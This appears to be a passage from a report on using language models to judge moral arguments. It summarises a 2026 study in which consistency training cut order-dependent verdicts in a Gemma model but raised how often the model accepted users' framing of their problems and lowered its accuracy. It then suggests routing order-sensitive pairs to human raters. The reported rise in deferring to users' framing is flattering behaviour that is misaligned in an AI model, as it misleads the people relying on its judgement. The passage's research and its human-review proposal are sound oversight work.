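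A model can also become more consistent without judging better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to write moral arguments. During training, the model compared pairs of its own arguments in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. After training, reversing the options changed its verdict on ambiguous moral questions 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But it accepted users' framing of their problems more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

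AI judges may be most useful for finding comparisons that need human attention. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested a larger Gemma model on pairs of arguments that people had already rated. Swapping the order changed the model's choice in 16.6% of the pairs that people found closest, but in only 2.6% of those with a clear human favourite. A developer could send human raters the pairs on which the judge's choice changes, and vary how those pairs are presented. This would still miss pairs on which the judge gives the same biased answer in both orders, so the developer should also send some of the pairs on which its choice stays the same.
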